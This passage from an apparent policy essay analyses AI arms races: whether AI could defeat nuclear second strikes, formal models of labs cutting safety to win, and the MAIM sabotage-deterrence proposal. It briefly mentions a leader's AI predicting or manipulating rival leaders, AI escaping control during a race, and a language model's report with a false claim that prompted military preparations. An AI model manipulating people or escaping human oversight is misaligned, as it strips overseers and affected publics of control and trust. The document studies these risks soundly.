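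The fourth row allows for misses. The United States has 44 interceptors to protect its territory from long-range missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55 percent chance of a hit. If misses are independent, four shots would stop a given missile about 96 percent of the time. At four shots per missile, the whole force could engage 11 missiles, and it would stop all 11 only about 63 percent of the time. Decoys would make this worse, because the defence would have to shoot at them too. In the last row, the laggard's missiles also become cheaper, perhaps because its AI is only slightly worse than the leader's, and the defender is again at a disadvantage.

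Pimpale would also put about 100,000 interceptors in orbit to hit missiles while their engines are still burning and before they release decoys. But the interceptors would circle the Earth, so nearly all of them would be in the wrong place at any given moment. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay that is otherwise pessimistic about nuclear deterrence, estimates that it would take more than 1,600 orbiting interceptors to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile. At $100,000 each, 1,600 interceptors would cost $160 million. At 1,600 per missile, 100,000 interceptors could stop about 60 Hwasong-18s launched together from one area, and many fewer modern missiles, which climb faster.

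An orbital shield like that would not stop a full Chinese or Russian attack, but it might stop the few missiles that survived a very successful first strike. A missile shield would still leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Winter-Levy mentioned Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, and bombs smuggled into the country in advance.

### Would a president believe it would work?

The attack as a whole could be a poor bet even if each part looked likely to succeed. Suppose the attacker has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at each of five tasks: finding the submarines, finding the trucks, destroying the silos, delaying the order to retaliate and intercepting the surviving missiles. If all five must succeed and their results are independent, the attack has a 77 percent chance of working. Interceptors can make up for some failures elsewhere, but probably not for a missed submarine, which can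 carry as many as 200 warheads.

An attacker couldn't test a disarming strike in advance. It could practise against models of the rival's forces, but not against every real submarine at once, and testing its malware on the real command network might look like the start of an attack. Lalwani asked listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system knew with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. The president would have to believe that the system had identified every decoy, and risk the country's survival on that belief.

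Winter-Levy and Lalwani conclude that second-strike forces will probably survive if AI advances at a pace that rivals can match, but they are less confident about a sudden leap. Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether the leader turns AI progress into military advantage faster than its rivals can adapt. If it does, the rivals' forces could be exposed for a time. Rivals would see a missile shield or a large network of ocean sensors being built and could respond, but they might not notice that the leader had become much better at analysing images it already collected.

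A hidden advantage is a poor tool for coercion. To make its rival give in without a fight, the leader has to reveal enough to convince the rival that it is helpless, and the rival can then start fixing the weakness. If the leader keeps the secret, it benefits only by launching a nuclear attack. Pimpale recognises this choice and expects the leader's better AI to keep it ahead of each new countermeasure. That would require the rival's cheap countermeasures, such as decoys and netting, to keep failing.

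Damage limitation would require less certainty. Rodriguez doubted that a leader would view an attack with 5 weapons the same way as one with 300, and Kroenig similarly argues that even a partial ability to limit damage is valuable. But that ability would not amount to a decisive advantage, since the rival could still kill millions of people. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage from an overwhelming one, which lets a state achieve its goals with almost no losses. The United States might have a decisive advantage over China and still decide that using it was not worth the losses.

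### Do nuclear weapons only buy time?

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* agrees with much of this but argues that most nuclear powers would probably still lose. According to the paper, the leader probably couldn't be confident enough in the success of a first strike to launch one. However, the laggard's arsenal only gives it more time, which is useful only if it can build advanced AI of its own.

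China has its own AI industry, so it could use the time to keep improving its forces until the rush of new technology slowed down. According to the essay, the United States would probably fail to overcome China's deterrent. Russia has a larger arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI. The essay predicts that Russia's economy and conventional forces will become obsolete, leaving it with little but nuclear threats until it collapses politically as the Soviet Union did. Smaller nuclear powers have fewer weapons and depend more on trade. North Korea, for example, depends on Chinese coal and food.

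The leader could speed up this decline with a series of small demands. None would be worth a nuclear war to the rival, but together they would leave it powerless. However, nobody knows in advance which demand would lead the rival to start a nuclear war. The essay acknowledges this, and suggests that the leader's AI might have to predict or manipulate the rival's leaders to avoid making that demand. It says those leaders would probably be much harder to manipulate if they had AI advisers of their own.

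The North Korean example weakens the essay's argument, because the country has been poor and isolated for decades, yet its government has survived and built a nuclear arsenal. The Soviet collapse also had causes other than falling behind in an arms race. Still, a constant thousandfold economic gap may be easier to live with than a growing one, because old weapons stay useful longer when the gap is stable. The essay's argument is strongest for a country with no access to good AI, but even Russia can download models that are a few months behind the best.

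### Fear of a lead that has not arrived

Fear of a disarming strike could cause a war even if such a strike never becomes possible. If a government believes its rival will be able to disarm it in five years, it has to act now, because submarines and silos take years to build. Pimpale expects such a government to add missiles, shorten the time its leaders have to decide and rely more on launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an attack, before any warhead lands.

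An invented example shows why adopting launch on warning can be reasonable. Suppose a government sees a 10 percent chance that its rival will gain primacy within five years, and counts that as a loss of 50 on a scale where nuclear war is a loss of 100. Its expected loss is 5. Launch on warning would halve that loss to 2.5, but it would also add a 1 percent chance of accidental nuclear war over the same period, an expected loss of 1. The total falls from 5 to 3.5, so the government is better off adopting the policy. If the rival's project was never going to work, however, the policy exposes both countries to a 1 percent chance of nuclear war without reducing any real danger.

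Other precautions carry similar risks. Winter-Levy noted that missile trucks have more accidents if they drive faster, and that giving junior officers the power to launch protects against an attack on the leadership but makes an unauthorised launch more likely. The country ahead in AI may also mistake its rival's new missiles and higher alert levels for preparations to attack, and build more interceptors in response.

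Rehman sees one effect in the other direction. If neither side can tell what is real, a government tempted to strike first may hold back because it cannot trust its own information. This uncertainty helps prevent a planned attack, but it helps much less in a false alarm, when officers have minutes to decide whether the missiles on their screens are real.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, 2026) argues that an all-out race driven by hopes of a lasting first-mover advantage is a serious danger to the United States. It favors making American AI and military forces resilient enough to cope with a rival's advances. Rehman and Lalwani both advise officials to be careful in talking about AI wonder weapons, since a boast could set off these precautions as easily as a real weapon could.

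The countries with the least secure arsenals are likely to react most strongly. Horowitz expects that states confident in their ability to retaliate will keep AI away from the riskiest nuclear tasks, but that more vulnerable states, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, may be tempted to automate them. In 2022 North Korea announced that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system.

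## Is a close AI race more dangerous than a lopsided one?

The wars described so far would begin with a decision to attack or a false alarm. An AI race could also end in disaster without anyone attacking, because building the winning system might be enough to cause it.

The Manhattan Project faced this kind of danger once. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere and destroy all complex life. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a study of technology races, opens with this episode. Teller's calculations were flawed, but some of the physicists went on worrying until the first test in July 1945. The project went ahead anyway, partly for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. After that test, building one more bomb carried little of this danger. Nuclear powers still traded safety for strength, but mostly in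 how they deployed their weapons. President Eisenhower let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion if they could not reach him, although he knew this made an unintended war more likely.

In AI, the danger could return with each more capable system. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) call loss of control a public cost because it threatens both the developer and its rival. A developer that skips safety tests gets the whole benefit of finishing first but bears only part of the harm if its system escapes control. Several researchers have built mathematical models to study whether a small gap between rivals strengthens the temptation to skip tests.

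### Two teams that know each other's strength

Most of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance of a disaster that ruins everyone.

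A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and its rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity towards its rival. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks its rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose both teams know that the leader's capability is higher by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the laggard can overtake it only by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. The laggard then wins, and its AI works with probability just under *s* − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader wins and the laggard gets (1 − *e*) × *s*. Overtaking is not worth the extra risk as long as *s* − Δ is no greater than (1 − *e*) × *s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1.

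| Leader's lead | Chance of disaster if enmity is 1 | Chance of disaster if enmity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) write out the payoffs in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* and also arrive at Δ/*e*.

The laggard's safety level limits how careful the leader can be. The laggard settles at a safety level of Δ/*e* − Δ, which is 0, meaning no precautions, when the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 1. If the leader then raised its own safety level above 0.2, it would lose. With an enmity of 0.5, the laggard settles at 0.2 and the leader at 0.4. The laggard never causes a disaster in this model, because only the winner's AI counts, but its low safety level forces the leader to take more risk. The teams might reach these levels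 gradually, each cutting its precautions a little in response to the other.

Extra competitors make the race more dangerous because they shrink the typical gap between the top two teams. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, the best of two teams leads by 0.3 on average, and the best of five leads by 0.15. With an enmity of 1, the average chance of disaster rises from 70 percent with two teams to 85 percent with five.

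The model measures a lead against the speed a team would gain by dropping all its precautions, so a lead of 0.2 is a fifth of that gain. If complete safety would delay a project by a year, the present gap of roughly three to seven months between released American and Chinese models would be a lead of 0.25 to 0.58. With an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster would then be 42 to 75 percent. If the delay were five years, the same gap would leave the chance at 88 to 95 percent. Nobody knows how long complete safety would take, so the model can't give a probability for today's gap. It supports only the claim that a larger lead is safer, other things being equal.

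Even that claim depends on the strong assumptions that the team with the better score always wins, that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that each team makes a single choice it can't revise. Dropping these assumptions changes the answer.

### When does it help to know the gap?

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that a race can become more dangerous when teams know more about each other's capabilities or their own. In one example, two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 3, so ability usually matters more than cutting corners. If neither team knows how capable either of them is, both choose complete safety. The average chance of disaster is about 15 percent if each knows only its own capability, and about 30 percent if each knows both.

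A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When both capabilities are public, any closely matched pair takes risks, including two very strong teams.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck to the race. They call a race decisive if a small advantage in the score nearly guarantees victory. A team whose score is 0.1 higher has a 62 percent chance of winning when decisiveness is 5 and a more than 99 percent chance when it is 50. As decisiveness grows without limit, the leader's safety level approaches Δ/*e*, as in the older model.

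In the model, rivals that learn they are far apart relax, while rivals that learn they are close cut back on safety to get ahead. The relaxing effect matters more when luck plays a large part, because cutting corners then gains a team little. In one example with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge if decisiveness is below about 6, and more dangerous above it.

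One view is that the race for the atomic bomb became more decisive as it went on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American government was spending heavily on a secret project. AI may be following the same course, if developers have become confident that more computing power and better AI researchers will reliably produce stronger models.

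Emery-Xu and colleagues also apply the model to the missile gap, when Soviet strength was hidden, and to the race after *Sputnik*, when both sides could see that they were close. These examples fit the predictions but test them poorly, because rushing a missile or satellite programme wasted money and sometimes killed people nearby but carried little of the shared accident risk that the model describes.

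Another of their results is more worrying for AI. If the loser also tests dangerous systems during the race, both sides become less careful, because each side's precautions put only itself at a disadvantage, while its rival gets part of the benefit. AI companies do run their strongest models internally long before anyone has won.

### A laggard with little to lose

Stafford and colleagues found that a close race is sometimes more dangerous than a lopsided one and sometimes safer. Hatz's review of nuclear comparisons cites their model only for the danger of closely matched competitors.

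In the model, each side's knowledge of the technology grows over time, partly by chance. In every period, each side either deploys the technology or waits to understand it better. A side that deploys a version at the limit of its knowledge is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both sides. The side that is behind can still win.

A simplified version of the laggard's choice shows why the gap can be dangerous. Suppose the laggard is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys its best version now, it has a 20 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, and otherwise it loses. A disaster counts as a loss of 1, and defeat as a loss of *e*, the laggard's enmity. The expected loss is *e* from waiting and 0.1 + 0.7*e* from gambling, so the laggard gambles if its enmity is above one third. If the gamble had only a 2 percent chance of winning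 and the same chance of disaster, the laggard's enmity would have to be above 0.83.

Suppose the laggard catches up and can get the same 20 percent chance of winning with only a 1 percent risk of disaster. It may still deploy, but each attempt is a tenth as dangerous as before, so catching up has made the race safer.

The effect reverses when there is less enmity or the laggard is weaker. The laggard then waits while it is behind, because deploying is not worth the risk, but deploys once it has caught up and can do so more safely. This means two sides are taking risks instead of one. If enmity is very low, both sides wait until they have mastered the technology, so there is no danger in either a close race or a lopsided one.

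An AI race is most dangerous when the laggard is too far behind to win honestly but close enough to win by cutting corners. Stafford and colleagues compare the two sides to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are level can hope to win honestly, and those far behind accept defeat, but a runner slightly too far behind to win honestly is tempted to take a short cut. The race is often safest when the laggard is too weak to win even by cutting corners, and it becomes more dangerous as the laggard starts to catch up.

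The result holds under conditions that may not last. The proof requires the cautious version of the technology to be much safer than the reckless one, and technical progress to be either slow enough or fast enough, although calculations suggest the pattern is more general. The analysis also assumes that the two sides settle on the least dangerous equilibrium.

The assumption that catching up brings understanding is doubtful for AI. A laggard that worked out for itself how a model behaves might well use it more carefully. But one that stole the weights of the leader's model, or trained its own model on that model's answers, would gain capability without learning much about how to control it, so it would be just as reckless as before and more likely to win.

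*Racing to the Precipice* describes a leader that drops its precautions because the laggard is close, while the danger in *Safety Not Guaranteed* comes from a laggard that gambles because it is not close enough. China's companies are only months behind and can build very capable models, so if the Chinese government thought an American victory would be nearly as bad as a disaster, China would be more likely to gamble than to give up. A slightly larger American lead would then increase the danger, and only a much larger one would reduce it.

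### When can a leader afford to wait?

Roussel and colleagues model a race in which each country either pursues superintelligence at a 15 percent risk of catastrophe or pauses to make it as safe as possible. In their model, a catastrophe can be far worse than losing the race. Both countries race when they are close and neither fears catastrophe enough to pause, and both pause when both fear it enough. Between these cases, a country with a comfortable lead may pause while the laggard races, because the pause gives the laggard a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues call this subversion.

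Their countries choose only once, so the leader cannot pause and then speed up when the laggard gets near. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) allows this. Two firms can change speed at any moment, while safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' full speed. A disaster can happen only while the leader's capability is ahead of safety, and the risk grows or stays the same as that gap widens. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

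One possible outcome is called pacing. The laggard goes at full speed until it catches up. The leader may continue for a while, then pauses until either safety research or the laggard catches up. Once the two firms are level and safety has caught up, they advance together at the speed of safety research. The leader gives up its lead because it expects the laggard to slow down too once they are level. But if safety research starts too far behind, the leader would lose too much by waiting, so it races on forever.

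The outcome depends on the size of the risk. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own capability, β the rate at which they shrink as its rival's capability grows, and *g* the speed of safety research as a share of full speed. Suppose the risk of disaster per unit of time is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety.

- If the risk is below (1 − *g*) × (α − β), the two firms cannot sustain pacing. Racing increases both firms' profits by more than enough to make up for the danger.
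- If it is above (1 − *g*) × α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not. Even against a rival that never slows down, a leader gains by staying within the safe limit for a while.
- Between these two levels, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

With α = 2, β = 1 and safety research at half of full speed, the two levels are 0.5 and 1. If safety research reaches 90 percent of full speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger is enough to make the firms hold back. Faster safety research helps here mainly because the firms gain less by running ahead of it.

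In one example from the middle range, a leader that slows down for a rival that never slows down earns only about 1.5 percent less than it would by racing, but that is enough to make it race. The same leader would slow to the speed of safety research if it expected the rival to do the same after catching up.

Hidden capabilities undermine this arrangement, because a rival learns of a burst of speed only after a delay. Suppose two firms have agreed to advance at half speed, and one secretly goes at full speed for six months before it can be detected. It gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work, which its rival cannot erase by speeding up too. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the danger is moderate, pacing survives only if the delay before discovery is short enough. Pacing survives any delay when the danger is very high, and does not survive at all when the danger is low. They suggest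 that outside evaluators working inside AI companies could shorten the delay.

This result is compatible with the finding that knowledge makes races more dangerous, because the two describe different kinds of race. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams choose only once, so they can't bargain, and learning that a rival is close gives them a reason to cut corners on safety. Firms that can watch and respond to each other can make their restraint depend on their rival's.

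Prompt information about a rival helps only if the firms trust each other enough. In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour slowing down if every competitor did. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who later joined the campaign for pacing, added that such an agreement would be hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), which predates the same authors' work on pacing, quotes these remarks and models two firms that cannot restart once they have stopped. If each firm sees at once that the other has stopped, both stop at a definite point. If they find out too slowly, they may race until disaster strikes. If each thinks its rival is too likely to be a firm that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

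Better monitoring can do harm for a while. Each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first, which can eliminate an equilibrium in which both would have stopped immediately. Monitoring then has to become even faster before stopping is attractive again.

### An experiment with 338 players

All these models assume that players calculate correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people play a simple version of the race. They paired 338 participants, who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward one and a half steps instead of one and paid more immediately, but it raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each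 extra round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

The two researchers registered their main predictions in advance, but the results did not support them. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but found no significant difference. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk to predict unsafe choices, and it did not.

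Among the other patterns in 2,888 choices from the second round onwards, imitation was the clearest. In every version of the analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were almost twice as high if the opponent had just made one. This fits the idea that rivals gradually lead each other to take fewer precautions.

The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is much weaker. When both players had just played safe, being further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice. A link at least this strong would appear by chance 4.8 percent of the time when the analysis accounted for each player's first move and 11.3 percent of the time when it did not, and only the first figure is below the usual 5 percent threshold. But in the same estimates, players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent were slightly more likely to make another if they were ahead.

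A researcher who tries several unplanned comparisons will often find one that just passes the 5 percent significance threshold. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment did not test behaviour under a shared danger. The result weakly supports the idea of a frustrated laggard, but it does not support any claim about how governments or AI companies would behave.

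### Does a lead buy time for safety?

Aschenbrenner and others who want the United States to stay well ahead argue that a large lead would let it slow down when AI becomes most dangerous. With a lead of a year rather than a few days, it could stop to fix a problem without being overtaken.

The table of leads and disasters above is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the model behind it partly assumes the conclusion. In that model, the leader gains no extra profit or power from being further ahead, so it uses its entire lead for safety precautions. When Fudenberg and Koh let profits rise with capability, the leader sometimes prefers to keep racing.

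It is also uncertain how much the time would help. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) works through a scenario in which three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates the engineering of AI models to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Gan takes two figures from the forecasters at the AI Futures Project. The chance of catastrophe is 75 percent at full speed and 40 percent under a regime that adds a pause of about 12 months. These figures are inputs to a scenario, not estimates. On the same assumptions, the chance would be roughly 57 percent with a six-month pause at the start and roughly 70 percent with a six-week pause.

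If every lab followed a common speed limit, the same period would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4 percent. A lead of three to seven months is small compared with the 51 extra months. A leader that slows down alone also achieves much less than a common rule, because in Gan's model its rivals slow down only partly.

A lead can last longer than its length in months suggests. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that a follower takes longer to erase the lead if it has relied on the leader's discoveries. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and stops. If the follower can match the leader's old pace by itself, it catches up in six months. If it had depended on copying and now advances at half that pace, it needs a year.

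Waiting may not help much if safety researchers need stronger models to study. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists this among the arguments for racing, although the paper opposes racing. Tests on a weak model may reveal little about a superhuman one, and capable models could do some of the safety research themselves. If so, the leader should wait to slow down until the last stage before dangerous systems, which requires its lead to last that long. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that leads erode quickly. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China, yet the gap between their best models on one comparison shrank from 9.3 percent to 1.7 percent in about a year.

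Partial progress on safety can also backfire. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, with enmity set at 0.3, the two sides hold back from using their most powerful technology if it has a 21 percent chance of causing a disaster. If researchers reduce that chance to 16 percent, both sides deploy the technology at every stage, and the overall danger rises. A leader that used its extra months to make a system somewhat safer, and then released it, might therefore create more danger than if it had not improved the system.

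The larger doubt is whether a leading developer would use its lead to work on safety. Some developers have done so. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, when it had no close competitor, and spent part of the time before releasing it in March 2023 on testing and safety work. But OpenAI also promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite press reports that the team never received that much, and OpenAI disbanded it in 2024.

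*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the closure of safety teams as evidence that developers are minimising the time they lose to safety. That may be so, but companies also close teams because of internal quarrels or to move the work elsewhere. OpenAI's record at least shows that being ahead does not guarantee that a company will keep its safety promises.

The Manhattan Project is a stronger warning, because its lead over Germany was enormous. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear Germany would lose the war. By then its leaders had other reasons to hurry, including the war with Japan. The United States behaved similarly in 1961, when it discovered it was far ahead in missiles but continued its build-up.

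A leader that underestimates its lead will not feel it has time to spare. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who cannot bear the thought of coming second might accept a double-digit chance of losing control. Such officials would need a very large lead before they felt safe enough to slow down.

Finally, the nearest competitor may be domestic. Suppose again that complete safety would delay a project by a year. An American company is six months ahead of a Chinese rival, with an enmity of 1, and one month ahead of an American rival, with an enmity of only 0.3. By the formula Δ/*e*, the company could stay ahead of the Chinese rival with a safety level of 0.5. Staying ahead of the American rival would require lowering it to 0.28, which would raise the chance of disaster from 50 to 72 percent. A longer lead over China would not change that figure.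 To use a national lead for safety, Washington would have to slow down all the leading American companies together.

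## Could threats of sabotage stabilise an AI race?

A leading country may not slow down by choice, but its rival might be able to force it to. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, bases its central proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), on that possibility. Under MAIM, each country would be unable to protect its most ambitious AI projects from the other, just as nuclear weapons left each superpower unable to protect its cities. Each would therefore expect any attempt it made at dominance to be sabotaged.

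### How the threat would work

Each government would watch the other's AI projects and threaten to disable any that looked like a bid for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected governments to do this even without an agreement, because a rival's superintelligence would endanger them whether or not the rival kept control of it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that even the leading country's allies would have good reason to fear a loss of control.

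The main trigger for an attack would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors, with almost no human oversight. Such a project could turn a lead of a few months into a decisive one. Ordinary AI products would not trigger an attack.

The attacks would start small. A government might begin with spying and covert interference, then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally attacks on targets that have nothing to do with AI. Strategists call such a sequence an escalation ladder. It gives the target a chance to back down at each step. It also lets the attacker find out whether mild measures are enough, according to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence.)

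Wildeford and Delaney explain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that this is meant to lead to restraint because China would rather risk a war than let the United States dominate it, and the United States would rather limit its AI than fight China. Both would therefore settle for slower development. To keep the arrangement stable, the two countries would discuss their red lines, allow inspections, build data centres far from cities and avoid fortifying them.

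Delaney later estimated how likely this is, starting with a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, Delaney gave a 60 percent chance that it would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and if it did, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25 percent. These are one analyst's guesses, but they show how an argument can probably be wrong even when each of its three steps is plausible.

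### What changes when the threat comes first

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| When the response comes | After an attack | Before the rival's project succeeds |
| What triggers it | A nuclear attack | AI research that looks like a bid for dominance |
| What it has to do | Devastate the attacker's country | Stop or delay a project |
| What the target can do afterwards | Very little | Rebuild, restart from a saved copy or move elsewhere |
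| What has to stay exposed | Cities | AI projects |

Wildeford and Delaney listed seven features that made nuclear deterrence work. They judged that MAIM lacked four of them, including a clear red line and a way to see the threat coming, and might lack the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that this was the wrong test because MAIM is a policy of prevention and does not depend on retaliation. They compared it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They also argued that the victim does not have to know who sabotaged its project, because the risk of losing the project is already a deterrent.

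The reply deals with the problem of identifying the saboteur but gives up the best-tested part of the nuclear analogy. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when mutual vulnerability kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first. MAIM makes striking first a standing policy.

Schelling wanted weapons to be safe from attack and cities to be exposed. An AI data centre is a little like both, because it is a valuable hostage, like a city, but may also be the source of its owner's future military power. If each country could still sabotage the other after losing its own data centres, neither would gain much by attacking first. Countries probably could do this today, because missiles and human hackers do not depend on the most advanced AI. If they came to rely on their best models for cyberattacks,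 destroying a rival's data centres would also weaken its ability to respond, and each side would have a reason to strike first.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a formula for how large the prize must be to make a nuclear first strike worthwhile. If the attack has probability π of disarming the enemy, costs *I* to carry out and leads to damage *D* if it fails, the prize must be worth more than (*I* + (1 − π) × *D*)/π. With π at 50 percent and *I* at 0, the prize must be worth more than *D*, so a more destructive war makes an attack less attractive. But in the paper's model of an AI race, a worse disaster does not make players more cautious, because waiting does not make the disaster less likely.

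MAIM is meant to add the missing penalty, but losing the project may be too small a penalty to deter the leader. Suppose dominance is worth 100 to the leader and the project costs 1. If sabotage stops the project 90 percent of the time, the leader still gains 9 on average by trying. Sabotage would have to succeed more than 99 percent of the time for the leader to expect a loss. But if each successful sabotage also led to wider attacks that did 20 in damage to the leader, trying would lose the leader 9 on average, even at the 90 percent rate.

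MIRI describes this as the difference between deterrence by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, and deterrence by punishment, which threatens a penalty even if the action succeeds. Strategists usually consider denial more stable. MIRI concludes that MAIM would probably have to rely on punishment, because sabotage can only delay AI. A cautious government might still give up at 90 percent, since it would probably lose a huge investment, but the example shows how much MAIM depends on that caution.

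### Can either side see the threshold?

A government has to know what its rival is doing before it can decide whether to attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that both countries are likely to misjudge each other's progress. They can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost far less to develop than leading American models, and senior American officials said it had surprised them. Progress could also be too fast for spies to follow, or spread across many laboratories. Spying could also raise tensions, because an agent sent to check on a rival's progress could just as easily steal its secrets.

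Arnold gives the example of American analysts who see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is close to superintelligence, when it is only preparing a national cloud service. Even fairly good intelligence would produce many mistakes like this if real bids for dominance are rare. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance in any year that the rival is running a forbidden project, and that American intelligence detects such a project 90 percent of the time but also raises a false alarm in 10 percent of the years when there isn't one. Only about 16 percent of its alarms would then be real.

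A false report can lead armed forces to prepare for military action. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, recounts a CNN story about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a language model to write an intelligence report in the spring of 2026. The report contained the false claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept the ship.

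Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that governments will fear one another's projects with or without a theory of deterrence, and that MAIM would at least encourage them to talk and to accept inspections. They also think the leading laboratories are easy to spy on because their security is lax.

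This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks dropping MAIM would remove the danger. But a public policy of sabotage also gives both sides new reasons to hide their work and to read ambiguous evidence as a threat. MIRI also argues that the plan for inspections is circular. A government would gain the right to inspect by threatening sabotage, but its threat would not be credible until it could tell when the rival had crossed the line. To avoid this problem, it might have to threaten something easier to find, such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI.

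A threshold can also be visible but too vague to use. AI already does much of the engineering behind new AI models, and its share could rise gradually, with no obvious moment for a rival to act. If AI did 90 percent of the research work almost instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go ten times as fast. At 95 percent, it would go 20 times as fast. A rival that waited for fully autonomous research before attacking would already have let the leader speed up twentyfold.

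Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not need an exact red line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure might lead to nuclear retaliation. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet no country has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. If verbal warnings fail, a minor act of sabotage can show a rival that it has gone too far.

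Ambiguity works well in the power-grid example because attacking the grid is never part of a country's normal business, so a rival can stay away from the line. AI companies improve their models all the time, and each improvement takes them a little closer to the line. MIRI would therefore draw it much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power. Inspectors could check those more easily, but both countries would have to give up or postpone many of the benefits of better AI.

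### Would sabotage work, and would it stay limited?

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) began this debate. RAND published it soon after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared. In his sequel, Mazarr repeats several of its objections to MAIM. He thinks the gravest is that MAIM would be deeply destabilising, because each side would be threatening to start a war without a clear sign of when the danger had arrived. He also thinks the threat is not credible, since neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

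MIRI doubts that smaller attacks would be enough. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can restore one if somebody interferes with the process. Malicious software might damage some hardware before its owner noticed, but turning off the power could save the rest. Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached.

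Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage would be easier than this. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are difficult to put underground. A few suppliers make the best chips, and a powerful country could block those supplies for months or years. Protecting all of this would take a long time and slow down the country that tried it.

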